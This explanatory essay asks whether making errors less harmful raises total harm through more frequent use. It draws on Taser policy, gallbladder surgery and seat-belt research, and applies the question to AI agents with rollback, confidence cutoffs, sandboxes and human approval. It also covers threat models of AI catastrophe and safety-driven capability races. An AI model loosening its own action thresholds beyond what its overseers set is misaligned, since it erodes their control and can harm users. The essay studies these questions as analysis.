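# Does making each AI error less harmful raise total harm through more frequent use?

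## What the question asks and how total harm is counted

Many safety measures make people's mistakes less damaging without changing their judgement. But someone who knows that a mistake will do little harm may act sooner, more often and on weaker evidence, and the extra mistakes then offset part of the reduction in harm. Safety researchers call this change in behaviour risk compensation. Whether it ever offsets the whole reduction is a factual question, and the answer may well differ between settings.

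Suppose a police department issues a Taser, a handheld weapon that fires electrified darts, to an officer who until now has had only bare hands, a baton and a gun. The officer meets a man who is shouting, won't show his hands and may have a knife. Before, acting on a wrong guess might have broken the man's arm or killed him. With the Taser, it usually causes a few seconds of intense pain and some small puncture wounds. The department, when it writes its rules, and the officer, in the moment, both help decide how sure the officer must be before firing.

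Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs by itself to finish a task, finds a block of old code that looks unused and considers deleting it. Its owner has set up rollback, so one command restores every file to an earlier state. Rollback reduces the time lost to a wrong deletion from perhaps a week to a few minutes. Here too, someone must decide how readily the agent should act. The owner does this through the permissions the agent gets, and the agent does it to the extent that it considers how much harm a mistake would do.

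Rollback reduces the harm from errors in an existing action, while the Taser adds a new option alongside the existing ones. This difference affects how total harm is counted.

### Total harm and the break-even rule

Call an action an error if, judged by its purpose, nobody should have taken it. The purpose of firing a Taser is to stop a threat, so firing at a man who posed none is an error, however reasonable the officer's fear was. The purpose of deleting dead code is to tidy a program without breaking it, so deleting live code is an error. Total harm, over some stated period, is then:

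total harm = number of actions × share of actions that are errors × average harm per error

Total harm is the number of errors times the harm per error, and the number of errors is the number of actions times the share of actions that are errors.

Suppose people make N errors a year and each does harm h on average. Total harm is N × h. A safety measure then cuts the harm per error to a fraction f of what it was, and the number of errors changes to M. The new total is M × f × h. It exceeds the old one when

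M × f × h > N × h, which is the same as M / N > 1 / f.

Under the break-even rule, total harm rises only if errors multiply by more than the factor by which harm per error falls. If a measure halves the harm per error, errors must more than double before total harm rises. A measure that removes 90% of the harm per error still lowers total harm until errors have multiplied tenfold, but one that removes only 10% stops reducing it once errors grow by about 11%. A little careless extra use can therefore cancel a modest improvement, while a large drop in harm per error can offset a lot of it.

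The rule applies to errors, not actions, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a month, and 10 of them are errors that each cause 10 units of harm, for a total of 100 units. Its owner adds a safeguard that halves the harm per error to 5 units and lets the agent act more freely. The agent now takes 60 more actions a month, and 15 of those are wrong. Actions have grown by only 60%, but errors have more than doubled, from 10 to 25, so total harm rises to 125 units.

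Every person, rule or system that acts under uncertainty has a threshold, the highest chance of being wrong at which it still acts. Raising the threshold adds actions that previously looked too likely to be wrong. If those chances are judged with any accuracy, the added actions will go wrong more often than the rest.

Harm per error has to be an average that includes rare disasters and the harm involved in cleaning up. Suppose a mistake used to cause 10 units of harm and now typically causes 1, except that one mistake in a thousand causes 1,000. Counting only typical mistakes would put f at a tenth and set the break-even point too high, at a tenfold increase in errors. The rare mistakes add about one unit to the average, so f is about a fifth, and errors can grow only about fivefold before the gain is gone.

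The count also has to include every option people might have used. A police department that buys Tasers goes from no Taser errors to some, but that increase alone doesn't show whether total harm rose. That depends on substitution, the use of the new option in place of an older one. An officer who fires a Taser instead of a gun greatly reduces the harm. Firing it instead of putting a hand on someone's arm may reduce the harm slightly or increase it. If the officer would otherwise have spent another minute talking, the Taser replaces no force at all, and any error adds to the total.

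Total harm leaves out the good that right actions do and the damage that follows when people fail to act. A city could therefore reasonably accept somewhat more total harm from mistaken Taser use if Tasers also prevented enough stabbings.

### What a Taser does and what the rules ask

The College of Policing's *Conducted energy devices (Taser)*, the official guidance for police in England and Wales, describes probe mode as the main way to use a Taser. The officer pulls the trigger and barbed probes fly out on thin insulated wires. Once two or more of them make contact, a current runs for five seconds, causing intense pain and some loss of muscle control. The person can usually recover as soon as the current stops, so officers have to get hold of them quickly. On older models, an officer can also press the device against the body, which many police call a drive stun. With no probes attached,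 this causes local pain but does not incapacitate. The newest model, the Taser 10, has no contact mode.

Police class the Taser as a less-lethal weapon, meaning one that should subdue people with a low but nonzero chance of death. The College of Policing warns of head injuries in particular, because a person whose muscles have locked cannot break a fall. The Chicago Police Department's *Control Devices and Instruments* (2025), a draft order on equipment, warns that Tasers can cause serious injury or death.

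Discharging a Taser means firing it or pressing it to the body. In England and Wales, "use" also includes drawing it, aiming it, putting its red laser dot on someone or making it spark as a warning, and officers must report all of these. The Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) counts 33,421 reports of Taser use in the year to March 2025. Of those that stated the type of use, 8% involved a discharge. Dividing injuries by all uses would therefore give a rate about thirteen times lower than dividing the same injuries by discharges alone.

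A use-of-force rule sets out when an officer may use which kind of force, and on whom. For Tasers, the central choice is how strongly a person must resist before an officer may use the weapon. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, called this the resistance threshold in a 2011 article. The Chicago Police Department's *Taser Use Incidents* (2025), also a draft, is a fairly strict example. Officers may fire at an assailant, meaning someone using or threatening force likely to injure. They may fire at a person who actively resists only under further conditions, for instance if they reasonably believe that the person is armed and presents a risk of serious injury, and no other reasonable option is available or likely to work. Neither running away nor having a weapon is enough by itself. Officers must justify every discharge separately, and they may not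 use the Taser to force compliance through pain.

Breaking such a rule is different from making an error. Another Chicago draft, the police department's *De-escalation, Response to Resistance, and Use of Force* (2026), requires reviewers to judge whether force was reasonable, necessary and proportional given what an officer on the scene knew, without hindsight. That seems fair to the officer, but it means a discharge can be within the rules and still be an error, because the object in the man's hand was a phone. A count of rule violations will miss all such cases.

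### Reversible and low-impact AI actions

An AI action is reversible if someone can undo its effects at a known cost within a known time. Version control software, which saves a snapshot of a program's files at each change, makes edits to those files reversible. It can't undo an email an AI agent has sent, a payment it has made or a password it has posted publicly. People also can't undo a mistake until they notice it. If faulty billing code runs for a month before a customer complains, restoring the old file takes a minute but doesn't correct the wrong invoices from that month.

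An action is low-impact if its effects stay small even when nobody undoes them. Engineers can arrange this from outside with a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system where an agent can break things without affecting the real one. They can also try to build the limit into the AI's goal. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed giving an AI the goal U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R measures how much the world differs from one in which the AI was never switched on, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. Sandboxes, undo and impact penalties are all impact-limiting designs, which limit what an AI system can change or damage but don't improve its judgement.

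Developers often also require a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. This catches some errors and so lowers a different term in the formula, the number of errors, but any error the reviewer misses does as much damage as before. Approval is best suited to irreversible actions, while the agent can take actions covered by rollback on its own.

### More use, more harm, and what police record

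A rise in use does not prove that a safety measure has backfired. The break-even rule determines whether the extra use raises total harm. Use can double while total harm falls by half. Total harm can also rise without any growth in use, if people move the same number of actions from good occasions to bad ones.

The definitions in *Use of Force*, a reference page from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, help separate frequency from severity. "Use of excessive force" means more force than an officer could reasonably believe necessary in a given incident. "Excessive use of force" means lawful force in too many separate incidents. Worries about less harmful AI errors are mostly of the second kind, in which each case looks defensible but there are too many. The National Institute of Justice reported concern that officers might overuse Tasers because they are easy to use and popular. Overuse here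 meant both using Tasers in too many incidents and giving too many shocks in a single incident. A count of incidents would not include the repeated shocks.

The formula needs the harm per error, but police records usually give the harm per use, which is the average damage from one use of force, whether justified or mistaken. For example, across the agencies that the National Institute of Justice described, between 17% and 64% of use-of-force events left a civilian injured. These rates combine cases like a man swinging a bottle with cases like a man who was only slow to understand an order. The harm per error could be lower than the overall figure, since people who pose no threat may struggle less, or higher, if mistaken uses fall more often on people who are frail or confused.

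The injury rate can fall while the total number of injuries rises. For example, officers might use force 100 times and injure 40 people. If they then get a milder weapon, they might still injure those 40 but also use force on 100 people they would previously have talked into complying, and injure 10 of them. The injury rate would drop from 40% to 25%, while the number of people injured would rise from 40 to 50.

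Researchers mostly cannot pick out the errors from police use-of-force records. In England and Wales, officers record the tactic, the reason for it, the outcome and any injuries, but the standard list has no entry for whether the force was warranted. The Home Office's *User guide to Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) also warns that nobody can tie an injury to a particular tactic, because one report may cover several. Each report describes one officer's force against one person, so three officers holding down one man produce three reports. In the United States, the FBI likewise says that its national statistics will not assess whether officers acted lawfully or within policy.

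So police data can show fairly directly whether use rose. They can also show whether total injuries rose, if the injury rate is multiplied by the number of uses. But they don't directly measure total harm in the strict sense, which counts only harm from errors. Inferring that requires an assumption about how the share of wrong uses changed.

There are three views of what happens to total harm when each error becomes less harmful. The first is that people act so much more often, and on so much weaker grounds, that the added errors outweigh the reduction in harm per error and total harm rises. The second is that people act somewhat more often, but errors increase by far less than it would take to cancel that reduction, so most of the safety gain remains. The third is that people stay careful enough to keep the gain only when the harm from their mistakes falls on them rather than on someone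 else.

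## The view that cheaper errors raise total harm

Even someone who judges every case correctly can cause more total harm when each error becomes less harmful. Cases that used to be too risky become worth acting on, and many of them go wrong.

### How careful judgement can add up to more harm

Suppose an actor, who could be a police officer, a company or an AI agent, faces 1,000 cases a month. Each case has some chance q that acting would be wrong. The actor knows q, and every value from 0 to 1 turns up equally often. A right action is worth 1 unit, a wrong one costs h units, and doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of acting is then

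(1 − q) × 1 − q × h

which is zero or more as long as q is at most 1/(1 + h). That is the actor's threshold. If a mistake costs nine times what a success brings in, the actor accepts at most a 10% chance of being wrong. If a mistake costs no more than a success brings in, a coin flip is good enough.

If the threshold is t, the actor takes 1,000 × t actions. The chances of error for these actions are spread evenly from 0 to t, so they average t/2, which gives 1,000 × t²/2 expected errors. Doubling the threshold therefore doubles the number of actions but quadruples the expected errors.

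| Harm per error (h) | Threshold | Actions | Errors | Total harm | Gain from right actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 100 | 5 | 45 | 95 |
| 4 | 20% | 200 | 20 | 80 | 180 |
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 125 | 125 | 375 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 800 | 320 | 80 | 480 |

When the harm per error drops from 9 to 4, errors quadruple. This exceeds the 2.25-fold increase allowed by the break-even rule, so total harm rises from 45 to 80. Total harm peaks at 125, when the harm from an error equals the benefit from a success. If the harm per error drops further, total harm falls, because the actor is already taking most of the cases and errors can't increase fast enough to offset the smaller harm from each one.

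Total harm in this model is 500 × h/(1 + h)², which is the same for h and 1/h. If an actor starts at h = 9, where total harm is 45, reducing h raises the total, which doesn't return to 45 until h reaches 1/9, an 81-fold reduction in the harm per error. A safety measure that removed 95% of the harm from each error would still more than double the total, from 45 to 107.

Gains from right actions minus harm from wrong ones come to 50, 100, 250 and 400 units in the four rows, so the actor does better on balance each time the harm per error falls. An actor who bears all the harm would be right to welcome these reductions, but other people may disagree if the harm falls on them.

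The rise and fall depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice, and the mix of cases is probably the most important. Suppose that acting has a 2% chance of being wrong in 900 of the 1,000 cases and a 90% chance in the other 100. Raising the threshold from 10% to 80% then adds no actions. The actor makes the same 18 errors throughout, so total harm falls from 162 units at h = 9 to 4.5 at h = 0.25. The view is therefore most plausible where many cases are doubtful, as when an officer can't tell what a man is holding.

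For total harm to rise, the actor also has to respond strongly enough. If h drops from 9 to 4 and the threshold stays at 10%, out of habit or because a rule fixes it, total harm falls from 45 to 20. If the threshold moves halfway, to 15%, total harm stays at 45, and it rises only if the threshold moves further than that.

An actor who underestimates h can do much more harm than one who estimates it accurately. Suppose the harm per error falls from 9 to 4, but the actor ignores rare disasters and thinks it has fallen to 1. The actor then accepts a 50% chance of being wrong and makes 125 errors at 4 units each, for a total of 500. That is more than six times the harm an accurate actor would do.

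The model also holds the value of a right action fixed while the harm from a wrong one falls. Some safety measures reduce both. For example, an agent allowed to change only ten files instead of a thousand does less damage when it is wrong, but also less good when it is right. If both halve, the threshold does not change and total harm halves.

Finally, total harm falls at the bottom of the table because the actor runs out of cases. If less harmful errors lead to new cases, for example because an owner starts giving an agent jobs that nobody had automated before, total harm peaks later or not at all.

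### Gallbladder surgery

Gallbladder surgery is a real case with the same structure. Around 1989, American surgeons began to remove gallbladders through a few small cuts, guided by a camera, instead of through one large cut. In *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994), Steiner and colleagues tracked the change using discharge records from all 54 acute care hospitals in the state. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying were 78% lower with the new technique. Across both techniques, deaths per operation fell from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992. But the rate of operations rose by 28%, and the total number of deaths did not change significantly.

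Operations would have had to rise by 50% to cancel a one-third drop in deaths per operation, but they rose by 28%. Total deaths should therefore have fallen by about 15%, a difference so small that chance variation in one state's figures could hide it. On this arithmetic, the extra surgery offset more than half of the gain, but not all of it.

Most of the extra patients were people surgeons would previously not have operated on. *Indications for and Outcomes of Cholecystectomy*, which compared patients from 1989 and 1993, traced nearly all the growth to planned admissions and to gallstones without complications. The paper interpreted this as support for the idea that doctors' thresholds for surgery had changed. It also found fewer infections and heart and lung complications in 1993, but more accidental injuries to the bile duct and other organs during surgery.

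In one private health plan, extra use more than cancelled the saving per operation, though the saving was in money rather than harm. According to *Increased cholecystectomy rate after the introduction of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, the cost of each gallbladder removal fell by 25.1% between 1988 and 1992, while the number of removals rose from 1.35 to 2.15 per 1,000 members. Total spending on gallbladder disease rose by 11.4%. Rates of appendix removal and hernia repair stayed about level over the same years, so a general increase in surgery is unlikely to explain the rise.

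The surgery example doesn't fully test this view. An operation that a surgeon would not have offered in 1988 isn't necessarily an error. Many of these patients were in pain, and the operation may well have been the right choice for them once it became safer. The records give deaths per operation, which is harm per use, and nobody sorted the operations into right and wrong ones. But the records do provide good evidence that a safer procedure can quickly and substantially change the threshold for operating.

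### Rollback and weaker checks on what the user wanted

For AI agents, the argument is so far a hypothesis. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) discusses agents that act for a person across several companies' systems. Before such an agent acts, software outside the AI model can check whether the action follows fixed rules, such as a spending limit, and whether it is what the user wanted. The first check has a definite answer, but Bhatia and Neuman argue that the second can only give an estimate. They propose a score for it, and the developer must then choose the minimum score at which the agent acts.

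A high cutoff means that the agent keeps stopping to ask. Users get tired of this and start to approve requests without reading them, which security researchers call warning fatigue. Lowering the cutoff leads to more wrong guesses. Bhatia and Neuman worry that easy, automatic rollback makes a low cutoff attractive. If the system releases a held payment or retries a failed application in the background, the developer can spare users the questions and let the agent guess. They describe this as moral hazard, since the developer gets the smoother product while others deal with the constant rollbacks.

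Lowering their confidence cutoff raises the error threshold in the model above. If an agent can act at 60% confidence instead of 90%, the threshold rises from 10% to 40% and errors rise from 5 a month to 80. Total harm then falls only if rollback cuts the harm per error more than 16-fold. Rollback might easily do that for a wrong file edit, but it's much less clear for most other things an agent does.

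Bhatia and Neuman give the example of an assistant that tries to rent an apartment for a user. It pays a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application fails. The letting agency's agent then demands biometric identification and a complete bank history, and a security monitor stops the whole process. The user loses the deposit, and no automatic remedy can recover it.

Elsewhere in the paper they recommend that the required confidence depend mainly on how reversible an action is, which means accepting weaker evidence for actions that someone can easily undo, yet they also fear that developers will do this. The recommendation and the fear are consistent only if developers count all the remaining consequences of an error, including computing costs, delay and the effects that rollback misses. Developers may find that hard because, as Bhatia and Neuman point out, nobody can directly observe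 what a user intended. User feedback mostly shows what people will tolerate, and a mistake that the system repairs in the background may produce no feedback.

The strength of the temptation today depends on how much agents can undo. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026), a review of public reports on 50 agent systems, checked for compensation, meaning a step that makes up for an outside effect, such as refunding a payment. Of the 38 systems that were not research prototypes, none offered it for the effects of an agent's own actions. Two removed records when a later step failed, but only records that their own software had written. These systems mostly rely on saved checkpoints to restore local files, and on sandboxes and human approval to prevent outside damage.

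So the easy recovery that Bhatia and Neuman have in mind barely exists yet beyond local files, which weakens their argument as a description of the present. But this gap could also lead to harm if a developer sets one general cutoff for an agent and relaxes it because files are easy to restore, since that also relaxes it for emails and payments.

Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that they have not measured the effect in working systems. They also note that researchers still dispute risk compensation even in safety engineering, where the economist Sam Peltzman raised it in 1975 in relation to car safety rules.

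### The dangerous valley

The concern about rollback is that it could lead to more errors of a familiar size. Two further arguments are about larger failures. In both, a safety measure allows people to deploy an AI system that can do far more damage than any used before. Total harm could then rise even if errors became rarer, because one failure that causes 1,000 units of harm is worse than a hundred that cause 1 unit each.

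Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call one of these the dangerous valley problem. It concerns large-scale accidents and misuse, and how they depend on alignment, which the paper defines as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Even a selfish developer will withhold a very badly aligned system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too and the system probably wouldn't be much use. If the system is very well aligned, the developer releases it and little goes wrong. The valley is the range in between, where the risk is low enough for the developer to release the system but still too high for everyone else.

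In a hypothetical example, releasing a system would bring 10 units of benefit to the developer and another 10 to the rest of society, while a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage to the developer and 900 to everyone else. The developer gains from release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society as a whole gains only if it is below 2%. At a 30% chance, the developer keeps the system in the laboratory, and the expected damage is zero. If alignment work lowers the chance to 5%, the developer releases the system, and the expected damage rises to 50 units, against benefits of 20. Further alignment work that lowered the chance to 1% would make the release worthwhile for society.

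A catastrophe here does as much harm after the alignment work as before it. The work lowers the chance that release is a mistake, and this is enough to bring a very large risk under the developer's threshold. Guest and his co-authors call this an example of risk compensation. In the threshold model, total harm could rise while everyone still benefited on balance, whereas the valley is a net loss. It exists only because the developer bears a small part of the damage.

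The argument depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If competition would have led the developer to release the system at a 30% risk anyway, alignment work cuts the expected damage from 300 units to 50, and there is no valley. Guest and colleagues assume the developer has a fairly accurate idea of the risk, but add that a developer without one could enter the valley unknowingly. They also extend the argument to regulators and others who influence a release, and to the decision to start or continue training a powerful system, which might be dangerous even before release.

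They don't conclude that people should do less alignment work. They expect that governments and foundations can handle the problem well enough to make their support of alignment very beneficial overall.

### The climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further and argue that, under certain assumptions, safety measures make things worse. They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Nobody should give it to her, because it won't prevent the fall and will only let her climb higher first, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

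The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. With safety measures, AI will on average be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

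It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors treat this as a puzzle, since the conclusion seems absurd and the reader has to decide which premise to give up. They exempt most ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, because these don't make the instruments or the burglars more dangerous over time.

Failure is less certain than it looks. A constant 0.1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total over all time stays below 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that risk can fall like this. They argue that every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while causing damage requires no precision. They add that danger will sometimes outpace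 safety for a while, even if AI helps with safety. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make failure certain, and they assume that AI keeps getting more powerful.

Whether a safety measure helps AI "climb" depends on the measure. One commenter on a forum page with the paper's abstract objected that the paper overlooks the main measure many safety advocates want, which is to pause or stop development. A pause keeps AI from climbing higher, so the third premise is false of it. Another commenter asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. That seems a little unfair, because although the argument relies mostly on its premises, they are separate claims that people can test separately.

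Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne gave the third premise more support in a later paper, *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They argue that researchers will keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems are safe, so a safe state doesn't last. They point out that many existing systems had almost no chance of causing serious harm, and developers went on to build more powerful ones. This is probably their most convincing point, because it assumes only that developers will keep responding to safety as they have so far.

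The second premise matters most for designs that make errors less harmful. Undo functions and sandboxes are meant to keep an AI system's failures from doing more damage as the system becomes more powerful. They correspond to a net in the climber's case. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept ordinary measures of this kind unless they speed up the development of more powerful AI. But they doubt that such measures can keep pace, since damage is usually harder to undo than to cause, and death can't be undone at all.

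They add that limiting damage can make the timing of failure less predictable, which raises average damage if potential damage grows ever faster. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years until failure. A failure certain to happen in year 10 causes 100 units of damage. Equal chances of failure in year 5 and year 15 cause 125 units on average, even though the average date is the same. This effect is weaker if damage has a ceiling, and limiting what an AI system can change or reach is an attempt to create one.

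They also allow an important exception. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely, and the climber can grab them on the way down, so her expected injury is smaller even though she may climb higher. An impact limit would be like a handle if it still worked on a much more capable system. It would be like chalk if it worked only on today's systems and gave their developers the confidence to build stronger ones.

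More seriously, the argument counts only the first failure, while total harm includes all of them. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times larger, but it also saves 2,000 lives. Letting the village be destroyed could be better only if that made the later attacks less likely.

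For AI, then, much depends on whether early accidents prevent later ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing happens, nobody halts AI development, and some years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. A visible disaster might have led to a ban. They mention that the Hindenburg fire ended the development of airships. But car crashes kill over a million people a year, and cars keep getting bigger. They also think an accident could produce a ban only if the AI clearly caused it and the problem was hard to fix with a small change. In a reply to critics, they stress that they want people to make use of accidents that happen, not to cause or allow them.

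Suppose an accident would kill S people and lower the probability of a later disaster that kills D people by p. Preventing the accident then leads to more expected deaths than allowing it if p × D is greater than S. If the accident would kill 100,000 people in a city and the later disaster would kill 8 billion, p only has to exceed 1 in 80,000. But an accident could also make the later disaster more likely, for instance if governments responded by racing to build military AI in secret. An equally small increase in the disaster's probability would reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate either effect that precisely.

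## The view that most of the safety gain survives

People who doubt that less harmful errors raise total harm can accept that safety changes behaviour, but they think the change is usually too small to cancel the safety gain. Part of their case is the theoretical argument that people eventually get no benefit from further use. The rest comes mainly from fifty years of research on car safety.

### How far extra use can go

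The economist Philip Trammell works through the theory in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), using a model with a single AI lab. People outside the lab first do some amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either turns out to be safe or causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Trammell sets the chance of survival at

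P = e^(−C/S)

This is 100% when C is zero. It falls as the lab pushes capability further, and rises with safety work. The lab's expected utility, meaning the average value it can expect from its choice, is

EU = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Trammell sets the lab's utility from a catastrophe at zero. If the AI is safe, the lab's utility is C + k, where C is the AI's capability and k is how much better the people at the lab consider life without AI than a catastrophe. Trammell measures capability by its value to the lab, so each additional unit of C adds one unit of utility.

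The lab raises C until the gain from a further small increase would equal the loss from lower survival. Setting the derivative of EU to zero gives C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is smaller than k. Substituting this into the first formula gives a chance of survival of e^(−(1 − k/S)) whenever the lab deploys anything.

If k is zero, meaning that the people at the lab think life without AI would be as bad as a catastrophe, the chance of survival is e^(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work others do. Each doubling of safety work leads the lab to double C, which exactly cancels the benefit. If k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, the lab deploys nothing until S exceeds k, so the chance of survival starts at 100%. Safety work beyond that point lowers it towards 37%. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the people at the lab think life without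 AI would be worse than a catastrophe.

So far this looks like an argument for the other side. But it assumes that more capability is always worth more to the lab, without limit. Trammell finds that unrealistic, partly because capability costs money, so even a lab with no safety worries would stop somewhere. Suppose k is 10 and the lab has no use for capability beyond 40:

| Safety work (S) | C without a ceiling | Survival without a ceiling | C with a ceiling of 40 | Survival with a ceiling of 40 |
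|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 50 | 40 | 45% | 40 | 45% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 40 | 67% |
| 400 | 390 | 38% | 40 | 90% |

Up to S = 50, the ceiling makes no difference, and safety work backfires. Beyond that, the lab already has all the capability it wants, so more safety work makes the AI safer. Similarly, total harm in the threshold model rose and then fell because the actor ran out of cases.

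How much the ceiling helps depends on the starting point. If safety work starts at 20, it has to quadruple before survival returns to 61%. If the lab was deploying nothing, no amount of safety work will bring survival back to 100%. The model therefore supports this view mainly for things people already do about as much as they would if there were no danger.

Trammell's real-world example is aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore led to more flights and more crashes. Later ones greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight, and pilots had little reason to give up that gain by flying recklessly, which would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money. However, the total number of crashes also depends on how many more flights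 there are.

Heroin is the opposite case. Trammell guesses that people use it much less than alcohol because it is so much more dangerous. Heroin currently causes fewer deaths than alcohol. If it were made as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually use it than now drink, and it would then cause more deaths than alcohol does.

How much of the safety gain survives depends on how much the danger was holding people back. If safety worries aren't restraining anyone, relieving them can't lead to more use. Trammell thought this was roughly the situation in AI in 2024, when even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. One commenter on his post agreed and added that developers might never show any real restraint, in which case safety work would reduce harm without prompting more use. Trammell expected increased use to offset more of the safety gain if developers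 could build systems that promised enormous benefits but carried large risks. He was writing about much weaker systems than today's, and he took no firm position on how large the effect would be for AI.

The effect also depends on the type of safety measure. In the basic model, doubling S lets the lab have twice the capability at the same risk, which encourages it to choose more capability. A measure that mostly protects modest use doesn't have this effect. For example, brakes that work only below 30 miles an hour make slow driving safer without giving anyone a reason to speed. Trammell therefore suggests, other things equal, improving the safety of the medium-capability systems that developers will deploy anyway, but not of the more capable systems that they are holding back out of fear.

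In this model, overestimating a safety measure also lowers the chance of survival. If k is zero and the lab believes people have done twice as much safety work as they really have, the chance falls from 37% to about 14%. But it is still the same at every level of safety work, so the lab's mistake doesn't make additional safety work any less useful.

Trammell concludes that people should take complete or more than complete compensation seriously, but that it is probably partial in most cases. Besides the ceiling, he points out that a more capable system takes time to build and deploy, and until then the safety work lowers the risk. But he says compensation is generally a bigger worry in arms races than with a single lab. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a model of competing developers, gives risk compensation as one reason why a safety breakthrough might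 fail to make AI safer.

### Peltzman's study of car safety

The best-known evidence that people can cancel a safety gain completely comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. In 1975 Peltzman compared the number of road deaths with his estimate of how many there would have been without these rules, and found no reduction. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars had offset the rules' effect on deaths among people inside them.

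Peltzman's claim implies that drivers ended up at the break-even point. If the rules had cut deaths per crash by a fifth, for example, crashes would have had to rise by a quarter to keep total deaths the same. So even if he was right, the rules didn't increase total deaths, though they failed to reduce them. His result strongly supports risk compensation, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that safety measures make things worse.

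Peltzman no longer defends the estimate. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview published by the University of Chicago's business school, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. But he still stands by the theory that people offset some of the effect of safety rules, and says the continuing debate is about how much they do so in particular cases.

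Most of the studies that responded to Peltzman found a smaller offset than he did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, analysed trends over time and found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits seemed to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of an offset.

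Chirinko and Harper (1992) disagreed. In *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down*, they predicted that two highway policies of the time, requiring restraints such as seat belts and relaxing speed limits, would together have only a modest net effect on deaths. Higher speed limits could well cost lives even if nobody responded to the belts at all, so we can infer little about compensation from the modest total alone.

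### Seat belts and the size of the offset

Seat belt laws offer a better test because American states introduced them at different times, so researchers can compare deaths in states that had a law with deaths in those that did not yet have one. The comparison also includes everybody on the road, even drivers who avoided a crash by driving carefully.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on actual belt use in every US state. They found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by significantly less than the federal road safety agency had estimated. Their results gave no significant support to the theory that belt wearers drive less carefully. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2024), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, updated this work with newer statistical methods. Primary laws, which let police stop a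 driver for not wearing a belt, were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. The effects of secondary laws, which police can enforce only after stopping a driver for something else, were smaller and less certain.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, are more sceptical about how much of the gain survives. They set estimates from different kinds of research side by side:

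| Kind of evidence | Estimated reduction in deaths |
|---|---|
| Crash tests and other biomechanical evidence | 25–69% |
| Reports of real crashes | 42–64% |
| Studies of state seat belt laws | 4–9% |
| Peltzman's comparison over time | 0% |

Maheshri and Winston argue that the high estimates of seat belts' effectiveness are inflated. A crash test can't show whether drivers wearing belts take more risks before a crash, and crash reports leave out everyone who avoided one. Cautious people are also more likely to wear belts, which makes belts look more effective than they are. These problems are serious enough that a safety engineer's estimate of harm per crash should not be used as a measure of total harm.

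But the gap between 45% and 5–9% doesn't measure risk compensation, because the first figure is the effect of a person wearing a belt and the second is the effect of a state passing a law, which changes the habits of only some people. Suppose belts reduce a wearer's risk of death by 45%, nobody drives differently, and a law raises belt use from 50% to 70%. Deaths should then fall by about 12%. If the law raises belt use only to 60%, they should fall by about 6%, which is within the range found in the studies of state laws. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different things, but they think the gap is too large to be explained that way. This arithmetic suggests that the difference in what was measured could explain most of the gap.

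They also point out that US belt use rose from roughly 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while deaths fell by only about 2%. If driving had not changed and a belt cut its wearer's risk of death by 45%, deaths should have fallen by about 14%. The gap is some evidence that belts changed how people drive, but smartphones also spread during those years, and a distracted driver can kill people whether or not they are wearing belts.

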